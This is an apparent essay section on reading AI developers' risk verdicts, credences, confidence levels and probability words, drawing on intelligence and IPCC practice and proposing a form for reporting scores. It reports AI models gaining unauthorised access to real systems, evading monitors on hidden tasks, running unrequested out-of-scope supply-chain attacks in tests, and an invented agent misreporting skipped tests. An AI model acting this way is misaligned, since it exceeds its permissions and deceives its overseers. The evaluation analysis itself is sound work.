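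### When precaution is worth its cost

Acting before one believes can be reasonable when the two possible mistakes differ in cost. A developer that leaves off the safeguards when the threshold has been crossed misses a danger. If it applies them when the threshold has not been crossed, it has raised a false alarm. With a credence of p that the threshold is crossed, the developer should act as if it is when

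p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The cut-off for p is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed danger. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 0.048. The table shows the expected losses for a developer with a credence of 0.1, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Cost of a missed danger | Cut-off | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
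|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 10 | 0.9 |

In the last two rows, a developer who is 90% confident that the model is below the threshold should still treat it as above. A precautionary verdict therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer believes the model has crossed the threshold. If wrongly treating the model as below the threshold is 20 times as bad as wrongly treating it as above, the verdict implies only that the developer sees more than a 4.8% chance that the model has crossed it.

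If the developer applies the rule consistently, "not crossed" is a much stronger claim, because the credence must be below 0.048, which makes the developer more than 95% confident that the model is under the threshold. OpenAI gives no such figures for GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers can't work out either credence from the verdict.

False alarms do harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send suspicious requests to a less capable model, which gives worse service to a security engineer doing legitimate work. Anthropic accepts that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, will block some harmless uses. The company bears much of this harm itself, while much of the damage from a missed danger would fall on other people. If it counts only its own losses, it may treat a missed danger as 4 times as bad as a false alarm when the public would say 20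 times. A credence of 0.1 that the system is dangerous would then lead the company to leave the safeguards off.

The rule also assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent half, the avoidable harm from a missed danger falls from 20 to 10, and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or 0.091. Weak safeguards are therefore less worthwhile, but their weakness may also be a reason to consider a stronger measure, such as not releasing the model.

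Low cut-offs make the label less informative. If a developer gives every new model the same label, the label doesn't help anyone tell the models apart. According to TechInformed, OpenAI was planning and testing future systems as if each one could reach High.

### From "very low" to "low"

Thresholds describe what a model can do, while words such as "low" usually describe the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but calls the resulting risk of catastrophe low but not negligible because it expects its filters and access controls to stop most misuse.

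Anthropic uses the same words for alignment risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions lead to catastrophe. Its verdicts in 2026 were:

- Claude Opus 4.6: Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible".
- Claude Mythos Preview: Anthropic judged it very low, but higher than for previous models.
- Claude Opus 5, July: very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.
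- Claude Mythos 5.1, September: low.

The first two verdicts both used "very low" as their main phrase even though the risk rose between them, so "very low" covers more than one level of risk. Anthropic's alignment update for Mythos 5.1 gives no probability for "very low" or "low", so readers can't tell how much the risk increased when the verdict changed to "low".

Over the summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic raised its verdict in response because it was uncertain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one.

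More doubt about a safety argument can raise a risk estimate even if the argument itself hasn't changed. An argument that a risk is tiny might contain a mistake, and the overall estimate has to include that possibility, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose the argument puts the risk at 0.1%, but the risk would be 5% if the argument were flawed. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%. With a 10% chance, it is 0.59%, about four times as high.

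When a verdict relies on a comparison with an earlier system, it inherits any uncertainty in the verdict on that system. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that it had rated the earlier Fable 5 as very low risk and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. If the Fable 5 rating was too optimistic, this argument for Opus 5 also fails.

Anthropic reports its confidence separately from its rating of the risk that AI will automate research dangerously fast. Its August 2026 Risk Report rates this risk as low, but with less confidence than earlier reports did, partly because models now do so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer measure improvements. This tells readers more than a single word would, since that word could change because either the risk or the confidence had changed.

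An outside reviewer can also question the support for a verdict without claiming that the verdict is wrong. Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this.

### The same credence with more or less evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can increase the weight without changing the probability.

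Suppose two evaluators want to know whether a model goes out of scope in more than 5% of runs. Both start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. One sees no incidents in 19 runs, and the other sees 47 in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives both a credence of 0.36 that the rate is above 5%, but further runs would affect the two credences very differently.

| Further evidence | Credence after 19 runs | Credence after 1,000 runs |
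|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One run with an incident | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Twenty runs without an incident | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Both evaluators need only their credence of 0.36 to choose immediately between safeguards and none. But another 20 runs could easily change the first evaluator's credence enough to change the decision, so more testing is likely to be worth the delay, while the second evaluator would learn little from those runs. Readers can't see this difference if an evaluator publishes only the 0.36.

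### Confidence in a safety case

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The top claim might be that releasing the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. Smaller claims support the top claim, and tests or other evidence support the smaller claims. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

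Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright argued in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment* (2007) that a proper risk assessment needs a number for confidence in a claim as well as the claim itself. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe this year is at most 0.1%. If nothing limits the chance when that claim is wrong, the overall probability could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt about the claim, which contributes 50 times the 0.1% limit the developer claimed.

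Confidence in a verdict depends on how the claims supporting it fit together. If the verdict requires eight independent claims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all eight are true is only 0.66. Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both assume that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and that assumption is their only weak point, the chance that both fail is still 10%.

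One claim in Anthropic's case on alignment is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do forbidden things unnoticed. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks without detection 22% of the time when it did not reason first and 13.9% when it did. Mythos Preview's comparable rate was 15%, against the weaker monitor in use at its launch. Anthropic decided that the claim was not significantly weaker than before. This was a judgement, since one new figure is higher than the old one and the other is lower. Anthropic supports two other claims with several arguments, and says that weaker evidence for one of these arguments changes little. That is less true if the arguments share assumptions.

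Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, found that such techniques can produce implausible results, and that their inventors had mostly supported them with illustrative examples instead of experiments or historical data. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about AI-assisted hacking. They found it difficult, but thought the attempt itself could improve the case.

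### Ranges instead of single credences

Some theories represent thin evidence with a range of probabilities instead of a single credence. In Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which builds on work by Arthur Dempster, an evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and may leave part of it uncommitted. If she assigns 0.02 to "crossed" and 0.68 to "not crossed" and leaves 0.30 uncommitted, her belief that the threshold is crossed is 0.02, the weight that directly supports it. Its plausibility is 0.32, which is all the weight she didn't assign to "not crossed".

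Belief and plausibility fit OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.3-Codex well. "No definitive evidence" corresponds to a low belief, and "cannot rule out" to a plausibility that isn't close to 0. An evaluator with no evidence would give both "crossed" and "not crossed" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A single credence of 0.5 would not distinguish her from someone with strong evidence on both sides.

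Zadeh objected to Dempster's rule for combining two sources of evidence. Suppose one investigator assigns 0.99 to sabotage and 0.01 to a faulty tool, while another assigns 0.99 to carelessness and 0.01 to a faulty tool. The rule discards the combinations on which they disagree and rescales the rest. They agree only on the faulty tool, so the rule gives it a weight of 1, although both investigators thought it very unlikely.

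Imprecise probability, which Peter Walley developed in detail in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), uses the set of ordinary probabilities that the evidence allows. If the probability that a system is dangerous could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.32, the decision rule may not give an answer. Suppose leaving a dangerous system without safeguards counts as a loss of 20, and applying safeguards to a safe system counts as a loss of 1. The cut-off for applying safeguards is then 0.048, which lies inside the range. The expected loss is between 0.4 and 6.4 without safeguards and between 0.68 and 0.98 with them, so a developer who wants to limit the worst expected loss should apply them.

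Defenders of single credences reply that the developer has to choose anyway, and that in choosing it acts as if p were above or below 0.048. Adam Elga gives a sharper argument in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose an evaluator is offered two bets, one after the other. On the first, she loses £10 if the threshold is crossed and wins £15 if it isn't. On the second, the payments are reversed. Taking both guarantees her £5. The first bet is favourable if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one. If her credence is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is favourable at one end of the range and unfavourable at the other, and many theories would allow her to refuse both.

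One reply is that she should judge the two bets together, which works when she knows about the second bet in advance. James Joyce gives a more general defence in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), where he argues that unspecific evidence does not support a precise credence.

Publishing a range also has a practical advantage, because readers weigh the two mistakes differently. The whole range from 0.02 to 0.32 is below the cut-off for a reader who considers the mistakes equally bad, and above the cut-off for one who weighs them 100 to 1. Neither reader needs a more precise figure. A reader who weighs them 20 to 1 learns that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, which they couldn't have learned from a published credence of 0.1. A full probability distribution over the model's failure rate could show much the same thing while keeping precise probabilities,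 provided the evaluator can justify the prior.

### What 29.2% of simulated runs can show

A frequency from a safety test looks easier to interpret than a verdict. In September 2026 AISI published a test in which Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people depend on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the permitted scope. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters off, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

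The test shows that Astra can behave this way, does so regularly in that set-up, and does so more than four times as often as Sol. AISI made a similarly limited claim about the real attack in its July test, calling the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and one clear case is enough to show that something is possible.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 29.2% of Astra's users will see an attack. With filters on, a rough estimate for real use would be

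rate of attacks = share of sessions that offer a similar opportunity × 0.292 × share of attacks that the filters miss

AISI's test measures only the middle number. If one session in 10,000 offers such an opportunity and the filters miss 5% of attacks, there would be about 1.5 attacks per million sessions. If one session in 100 offers one and the filters miss 20%, there would be 584 per million. The middle number may also differ in real use, because the released version of Astra may behave differently and a model may act differently if it recognises a simulation.

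Astra looks more dangerous than Sol in one simulation, but a different choice of tasks can reverse the comparison. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, which produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour and 73 about Sol's. Socket cautions that these better results don't establish that Astra will stay within scope everywhere.

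Testers turn off filters to measure what the model itself can do, as OpenAI explained about AISI's July test. Some people also use models without filters outside of tests. Anthropic reports its hacking results for Mythos 5.1 without safeguards partly because vetted security users can get the model that way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models reached real systems during tests without filters because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Without filters, the last factor in the formula is 1, so if one session in 10,000 offers an opportunity, the estimate rises from 1.5 attacks per million sessions to 29.

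## How to report a score so that it is understood

An evaluator can calculate a score correctly and still mislead readers. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have had the same problem for decades, and researchers have measured how badly readers misunderstand them.

### What readers take probability words to mean

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped approve the report, writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A senior State Department official told him that he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

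A survey published by the CIA found no consensus on what "serious possibility" means either. Analysts most often put it at 60% and policy officers at 70%, but only about half of each group came within 10 points of its most common answer. Respondents agreed more on "unlikely". Both groups most often put it at 20%, and about 80% of each group came within 10 points of that.

Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary of five bands, in which "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points. He had started with 11 phrases but decided that analysts' evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. He conceded their point that many readers want only a general impression and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. The agencies did not adopt his vocabulary.

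The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, adopted an official scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether it worked. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities they could have meant.

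One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also look up the official definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the word every time it appeared. The table compares the first two groups with the last two.

| Word | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
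| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, "very unlikely" and "unlikely" had the same median. Half of the sentences with these two words contained a double negative, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant" warming, which may have made them harder to understand. But the double negatives are probably not the main reason the medians matched, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

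Printing the official numerical range in the sentence itself reduced the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%. The official table helped less. When volunteers gave their lowest and highest values, both fell inside the official range 13% of the time without the table and 19% of the time with it.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study that repeated the comparison between the official table and numbers in the text, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Numbers in the text again brought the estimates closer to the official meanings, and made people's interpretations of the words more similar across languages.

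The official scale may be part of the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that such scales vary greatly and that few have been tested. They derived new cut-offs from the way Americans said they normally use the four words, then applied them to answers from Australia and the UK. They found that about 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's. But the panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than ordinary usage, so matching ordinary usage means widening them, which makes the words less informative.

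People may find it easier to rank phrases that express uncertainty than to put numbers on them. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, used four language models to rank 42 phrases such as "likely" and "cannot be excluded". Six doctors then compared 50 pairs of phrases, and each agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of the pairs. A ranking is enough to decide which transcript to read first, but not to decide whether a probability is above a cut-off such as 0.2.

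### Two official scales

All US intelligence agencies now have a fixed vocabulary too, set out in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The climate panel's rules are in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| ICD 203 term | Range | Climate panel term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
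| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report. The climate ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A company that writes "likely" in a safety report without naming a scale could mean anything from 55% to 100%.

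Both systems separate likelihood, which is the probability of an event, from confidence, which describes the basis for the judgement. ODNI says confidence can depend on factors including the logic and the quantity and quality of the sources. The climate panel has five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

Likelihood is reported separately from confidence because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The two evaluators with a credence of 0.36, one after 19 runs and the other after 1,000, would report the same likelihood but different confidence. Similarly, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

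The two systems combine the two statements differently. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The climate panel lets authors leave out the confidence level if it is "high" or "very high", so readers should be able to assume that a likelihood without one is based on good evidence.

### Where users still mix them

Senior readers of intelligence reports were confused when the likelihood and confidence scales appeared in one sentence, according to a paper released by National Intelligence University (2024) with information up to April 2019. The 2015 rule was meant to fix this, but agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in 2018. One difficulty is that the same things, such as the quality of the sources, affect both judgements. In the paper's invented example, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" can go with moderate confidence,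 but "almost certainly will invade" can't sensibly go with low confidence, because evidence that weak wouldn't justify near-certainty.

Climate authors can also confuse confidence with likelihood. Janzwood (2020) interviewed 14 people who had worked on the panel's special reports for *Confident, likely, or both*. Most treated the two scales as different, but one said that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust in a finding. An older version of the guidance had encouraged this confusion by attaching odds to confidence levels, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance". The 2010 version says that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability.

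That instruction is hard to follow, because the guidance also defines confidence as confidence "in the validity of a finding". On the credence account, a person's confidence that a finding is true is a probability. Confidence can be kept separate from probability only if it refers to the evidence and not to the finding. There is also no mechanical way to assign a confidence level. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that the levels often come from expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat.

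An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by describing the evidence directly. "No incidents in 19 runs" gives readers more information than "low confidence", and they are less likely to mistake it for a probability.

### What AI documents ask for

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. In the climate panel's terms, this is a reason to be less confident in conclusions drawn from such tests, but it doesn't make any particular harm more or less likely.

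The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of each serious risk. They may use numbers or words, such as the code's examples "moderate" and "unlikely". The code doesn't attach percentages to these words, so two companies could use "unlikely" for very different probabilities. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold.

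Standards for reporting individual tests, such as NIST's draft guide, focus on statistics. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to report the uncertainty in a result, the number of runs, and what findings would have changed their conclusion.

A developer could follow all this advice and still publish "deceptive: 0.7, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.76" without saying what the 0.7 measures.

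### A form with seven entries

The form below lists what a reader needs to interpret a score. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which a classifier has scored one of the coding agent's sessions and investigators have not yet recovered the agent's working notes.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that the score is about | In this session, the coding agent deceived the user about its tests. |
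| Reading | Class probability, degree, shared properties or expected judgement | Class probability |
| Definition of the class | What counts and what doesn't, including a likely borderline case | The agent told the user that all the tests had passed, although its notes record that it had skipped some. A careless summary with no such note doesn't count. |
| Population | The cases or judges behind the number | 200 earlier sessions of the same agent, in the same harness, with classifier scores between 0.65 and 0.75. Investigators read the notes for all 200. |
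| Number and interval | The score, and what the interval covers | 0.70, because 140 of the 200 sessions were deceptive. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such sessions that are deceptive is 0.64 to 0.76. |
| What would change it | Evidence that would raise, lower or settle the score | The notes would settle it. A log showing that a faulty tool had reported a full run would lower it. |
| Decision | What someone will do with the score, and the cut-off | Whether to suspend the agent until investigators recover the notes. The developer suspends it at any probability above 0.2. |

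The definition of the event matters as much as the number. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a forecast that an ocean current is very unlikely to undergo "a large abrupt transition". Readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, as well as about what "very unlikely" means. They recommend using probability statements mainly for precisely defined events. The definition in the form refers to a note that investigators can look for, rather than to the agent's purpose. It is narrower than the everyday meaning of "deceptive", so an agent that deceives without leaving a note would not count.

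The interval also needs a label saying that it describes the sessions behind the score, not this one, which either was deceptive or was not. The interval does not affect the decision here, because even its lower end is far above the cut-off of 0.2. If the evaluator had seen only ten earlier sessions, two of them deceptive, the score would be exactly at the cut-off, and she would have good reason to check more sessions before anyone acted on it.

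The "what would change it" entry follows ICD 203, under which analysts should, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgements. The entry also exposes mistakes about which reading of the score applies. For example, if an evaluator writes "nothing, because all the facts are known", the score is not a class probability unless it is 0 or 1.

Some entries differ for other readings of a score. For a checklist score, the definition includes the list, the weights and any required items, and the population is the set of known cases used to choose a cut-off. For an expected judgement, the population entry lists the people whose answers the score predicts, and the question and material they would see. For a degree, the definition gives the end points and the curve between them, and the interval could show how far the score moves when those end points vary within a reasonable range.

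### Three statements rewritten

| Reading | Misleading statement | Clearer statement |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | The agent's report was 70% deceptive. | There is a 70% chance that the agent knew it had skipped tests when it said they had all passed. |
| Shared properties | GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. | GPT-5 scores 57 out of 100 on a checklist of ten mental abilities, with no points for storing long-term memories. |
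| Expected judgement | This comment is 80% toxic. | About 80 in 100 regular members of this forum would call this comment toxic. |

The first statement sounds as if it measures a degree, or as if 70% of the sentences in the report were false. The second suggests that 57% of the work is done. A reader of the third can't tell that the number describes people's answers, or which people gave them.

The clearer statements are longer, mostly because they replace a vague word with what the evaluator checked. Unlike "80% toxic", they can also be tested and found wrong, for example by asking 100 members of the forum about the comment.

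### If people read only the headline

Evidence supports the objection that hardly anyone will read a seven-entry form. In the 2009 experiment, volunteers could open the official definitions with one click, yet most of the ranges they gave still didn't fit those definitions. Summaries also lose information. Janzwood found that statements marked as low-certainty were fairly common in the chapters of the climate panel's special reports but had almost disappeared from the summaries for policymakers. Some report authors said this was because space was short and governments wanted to hear what scientists know.

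The full form is still useful to the few people who check a score, such as regulators, journalists and other evaluators. Everyone else depends on the headline, which must keep the form's entries for the claim, the reading and the number. A short phrase such as "chance that", "out of 100 on a checklist" or "in 100 members would call" is enough to give the reading.

The headline for an expected judgement also needs to name the population whose answers it predicts. The interval belongs in the headline if the decision would be different at its two ends. With a cut-off of 20%, "between 5% and 40%" is a less misleading headline than "20%". The definition can stay in the full form if the claim avoids the disputed word, for example by saying "knew it had skipped tests" instead of "deceptive".

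A headline for the invented case might be "70% chance that coding agent knowingly misreported its tests", which is seven words longer than "deceptive: 0.7".

Some readers will misunderstand even a careful headline, just as some misunderstood the climate panel's sentences that included the ranges. ODNI treats this as a question of accuracy, because readers should receive the message the analyst intended. Evaluators can test a headline with little effort before publishing it by showing it to 12 people from the intended audience and asking each to explain what the number means. If one in five readers would misunderstand it in the same way, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will.
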